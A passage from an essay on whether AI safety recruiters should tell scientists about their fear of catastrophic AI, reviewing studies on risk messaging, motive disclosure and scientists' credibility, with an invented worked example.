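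Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. They came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and their best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. They say they have not tested any of these explanations on messages about AI.

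The method forces people to rank messages, so it cannot show that existential risk puts anyone off. A message could come last and still persuade many people to sign. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also drag down a whole theme. This happened to mental health with "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, people picked messages on mental health as best and worst about equally often. Better wording might also have improved the result for existential risk. Finally, the respondents were choosing a reason to join a political campaign, whereas the neuroscientist is choosing a research project and may be attracted by a problem that would bore most voters.

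Still, the result should worry those who recommend bluntness based on their own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues say that members of the AI safety community are unusual in having responded to warnings of mortal danger by acting. People who joined because someone frightened them will naturally think that frightening people works. They also mostly know others who joined the same way, and seldom meet people who heard the warnings and didn't join.

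Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, then using the public's concern to win safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also protect against catastrophe. AI ethics researchers might call this borrowing harms. The plan is fairly honest, since they have published it and the rules would help with the harms they mention. But they admit that such a campaign could win only parental controls on chatbots, in which case they would have worked on something other than what they most feared.

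Some AI ethics researchers say that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, and a recruiter might also keep quiet about extinction for fear of distracting scientists in this way. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this effect in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

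Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction claim predicts. But this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of comparisons, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

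This is good evidence that, for at least a few minutes after hearing about extinction, a scientist will still care about false answers in hospitals. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of such headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also leave open how existential risk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. For example, a donor can move money away from discrimination research without changing anyone's opinion of discrimination.

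### Trusting someone who admits a motive

A test that asks people to choose between slogans would show which message they like, but not whether they trust someone who discloses a motive. A neuroscientist might find the argument about extinction unconvincing and still think better of the recruiter for mentioning it. Or the neuroscientist might love the scientific puzzle, join, and then trust nobody on the project after learning who paid for it.

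People guess at motives when none are stated, and they take stated motives seriously. *Controversy matters* describes an experiment in which people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only reported recent findings. In an experiment on an imaginary company, reported in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Corporate Intent* (2026), 68 per cent of respondents believed that the firm's main goal was to reduce pollution when its chief executive said so. The share was 30 per cent when the chief executive gave no reason and 12 per cent when the chief executive put profit first.

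Marketing researchers have studied what happens when a company admits to self-interest. *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003) describes an experiment in which Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier had 160 students at an American west coast university read about unnamed companies doing good works. In one scenario, a software company paid its employees to teach people to use computers. One version mentioned only the social problem, and another added that the company hoped to expand the market for its products. The students then said why they thought the company had started the programme, and rated the company on qualities such as sincerity and trustworthiness.

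When the self-interest was fairly obvious, students thought worse of a company that did not acknowledge it, and companies that did acknowledge it suffered no apparent harm. But students who had not noticed any self-interest thought worse of a company that confessed to it. This suggests that candour hurts a recruiter least with scientists who already suspect the motive and most with those who know nothing about AI safety, who are also the easiest to mislead. A recruiter who cared only about the immediate response would therefore adopt the ugly policy of being open with the well-informed and silent with everyone else. The experiment ended too early to show what the unsuspecting students would have thought if they had found out a year later.

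de Vries, Terwel and colleagues (2015), in *Sustainability or Profitability?*, seemed to provide stronger support for admitting self-interest. Their participants read that an invented oil company was investing in technology to capture carbon dioxide, and that its reason was either the environment or profit. They then rated on a seven-point scale how far the company was greenwashing. In three experiments the company that claimed to care about the environment scored 5.50, 4.96 and 5.17, while the one that wanted profit scored 3.56, 3.65 and 3.43. These are very large differences, but the three experiments had only 157 usable participants between them.

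These findings have not held up well. Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated the second experiment in Norway as part of a larger study with 516 participants. The oil company scored 4.30 when it cited the environment and 4.41 when it cited profit, so the effect did not replicate. Carbon capture had been controversial in the Netherlands when de Vries and colleagues collected their data, which may have made people there more suspicious. The original result may instead have been a fluke of small samples.

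Løhre and colleagues added a version in which the company gave both reasons. People suspected this company of greenwashing about as much as the others, and liked it better than the one that mentioned only profit. This is mildly encouraging for a recruiter who wants to tell the neuroscientist both that the lie detector would make medical software more reliable and that the funder is afraid of losing control of future systems. But van Prooijen, Bartels and Meester (2020), in *Communicated and attributed motives for sustainability initiatives in the energy industry*, found that energy companies seemed less sincere if they admitted to a financial or legal motive.

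Recruiters are only loosely comparable to companies. People understand why a company wants money, so an admission of greed is believable. A recruiter who fears human extinction has a public-spirited motive, but some listeners find it bizarre. They may doubt the recruiter's judgement more than the recruiter's honesty, and experiments on oil companies can't show how much that would matter.

### When scientists disclose their values

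Experiments on how people judge scientists are more relevant here. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, showed 494 Americans a slide from a talk by an invented scientist, Dr Spence, about a chemical used in plastics. Spence concluded either that the chemical harmed people or that it didn't. In some versions he also said he prioritised public health or economic growth, and in others he mentioned no values. Participants rated him on a seven-point scale for qualities such as competence and honesty.

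Stating a preference for economic growth lowered Spence's score by 0.75 points on average, and stating one for public health lowered it by 0.31. The drop depended on whether his conclusion suited his values. Among participants who themselves put public health first, saying that he valued public health lowered his score by 0.63 points if he concluded that the chemical was harmful, but hardly at all if he concluded that it was harmless. Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory, and some of their subgroups were small. Still, the pattern makes sense, since people presumably discount a finding that the scientist wanted to reach, even when they wanted it too.

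A funder that fears deceptive AI should therefore expect readers to doubt its lie detector when it finds lies. If the project also publishes the tests in which models were honest, being open about the fear will probably harm it less. The neuroscientist's independence would also help, provided readers know that the neuroscientist did not initially share the funder's opinion.

Disclosure can also increase trust. Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021), in *When research is me-search*, gave 314 people in Germany, most of them students, a proposal for research on how colleagues treat queer employees. The researcher said either that they were homosexual and affected by their own research or that they were not. Participants trusted the affected researcher slightly more, by 4.92 to 4.66 on a six-point scale. The difference came from people who were especially sympathetic to the subject, while those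 who were less sympathetic showed no clear preference. Across this and a second study, with 621 participants in total, a personal motive helped the researcher with a favourable audience and hurt with an unfavourable one, and the reaction extended to the whole field of research.

Dr Lohr disclosed something in both versions of the proposal that the first group read, so the experiment can't show how either disclosure would have compared with silence. It does suggest that an average can hide opposite reactions. A scientist who already worries about AI might trust a recruiter more for sharing the worry, while one who considers it a rich man's fantasy might trust the recruiter less, and perhaps the whole field of interpretability too.

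Some recruiters not only admit to a fear but also campaign, for example to halt the training of more capable models. Experiments on climate scientists suggest that campaigning can harm a scientist's reputation. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, had 491 Americans compare a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave public talks as a neutral expert. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In a second study, 636 people read about a scientist whom police had arrested for blocking a railway and another who only taught and did research. They rated the arrested scientist as less competent and more hypocritical, and had less trust in that scientist's field.

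Thürmer and colleagues describe these losses as small but reliable. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 2,856 participants, which found no sign that a scientist lost credibility by joining a protest rather than just endorsing it. But Thürmer and colleagues point out that this experiment did not include a scientist who stayed out of the matter.

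This is somewhat reassuring for recruiters, because explaining why one funds a project is much milder than sitting on a railway line. The statistician whose results an advocacy group uses in a campaign has more reason to worry, and could lose some of the public's trust because of what others in the field have done, even without saying anything political. Recruiters therefore have a practical reason to disclose any campaign they are planning, as well as the fear behind it.

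In all these experiments, members of the public rated strangers. A scientist deciding whether to join a project will also think about colleagues. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the risk of losing credibility with the public from the risk of losing it with other scientists, who judge whether someone's work is objective. The neuroscientist might trust a candid recruiter completely and still decline because colleagues in the department would ridicule the move.

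### An illustration with 100 scientists

As an invented example, suppose a recruiter approaches 100 scientists without mentioning catastrophe, and 20 join. If 30 per cent of them do work relevant to preventing one, the recruiter has six useful scientists. Another recruiter approaches 100 similar scientists and is candid. Only 10 join, but they know what the work is for, and 70 per cent of them do relevant work, which makes seven useful scientists.

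Now suppose that half of the 20 scientists who heard nothing about catastrophe later discover the motive, and that half of those leave, so 15 remain. If the leavers are as likely as the others to be doing relevant work, the expected number of useful scientists falls from six to 4.5. But the advantage of candour depends on the assumed share of each group doing relevant work. If that share is half in both groups, silence still yields considerably more useful scientists, even after the departures.

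| Illustrative assumptions | Silence | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant work: 30% after silence, 70% after candour | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 |
| The same, but five scientists discover the motive and leave | 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 |
| Five leave, and 50% of each group does relevant work | 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |

If 15 scientists remain in the group recruited without candour about motives and 10 remain in the candid group, silence produces more useful work when the share of scientists doing relevant work is more than two-thirds of the share in the candid group. For example, if 70 per cent of the candid group does relevant work, the other group needs only about 47 per cent to match it. Nobody has measured either rate, so any confident claim about whether candour leads to more useful work is largely a guess about these numbers.

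The silent group's rate is low because its scientists follow whatever interests them, but a funder can raise it by specifying the experiments and checking proposals for relevance, without asking what anyone believes. The candid group may also be larger than 10 if the recruiter explains that sceptics are welcome. In the last row of the table, candour would match silence if it attracted 15 scientists.

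The assumption about leavers may make silence about motives look better than it is. Scientists who study how models behave when nobody is watching are more likely to find out why the funder cares than those who work on blurred photographs. In the worst case, all five leavers would come from the six who were doing relevant work. Losing a scientist after two years also does more harm than having one decline an invitation, particularly if doctoral students depended on the grant, and the scientist may warn colleagues against the next recruiter. A count of useful scientists includes none of this, nor the wrong done to someone who would have refused had they known the motive, and who never finds out.

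### A cheaper confession

Speaking openly about losing control of AI is less risky in late 2026 than it was when Hobbhahn was talking to academics. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the same day that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

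For the same reason, recruiters who say nothing about their motive probably avoid less embarrassment than before and run a greater risk of seeming evasive. If Forehand and Grier's students are typical, people think less of those who hide a motive that is easy to guess, and more scientists can now guess this one.

The change does not apply equally to everything a recruiter might confess. It is now respectable to say that people could lose control of AI, but not that everyone will probably be dead in ten years. Some scientists may also be less receptive to the fear when it comes from the head of an AI company, since they can reasonably suspect a sales pitch. As governments take up the subject, opinions about it may divide along party lines, in which case a recruiter's candour could attract scientists on one political side and repel those on the other.
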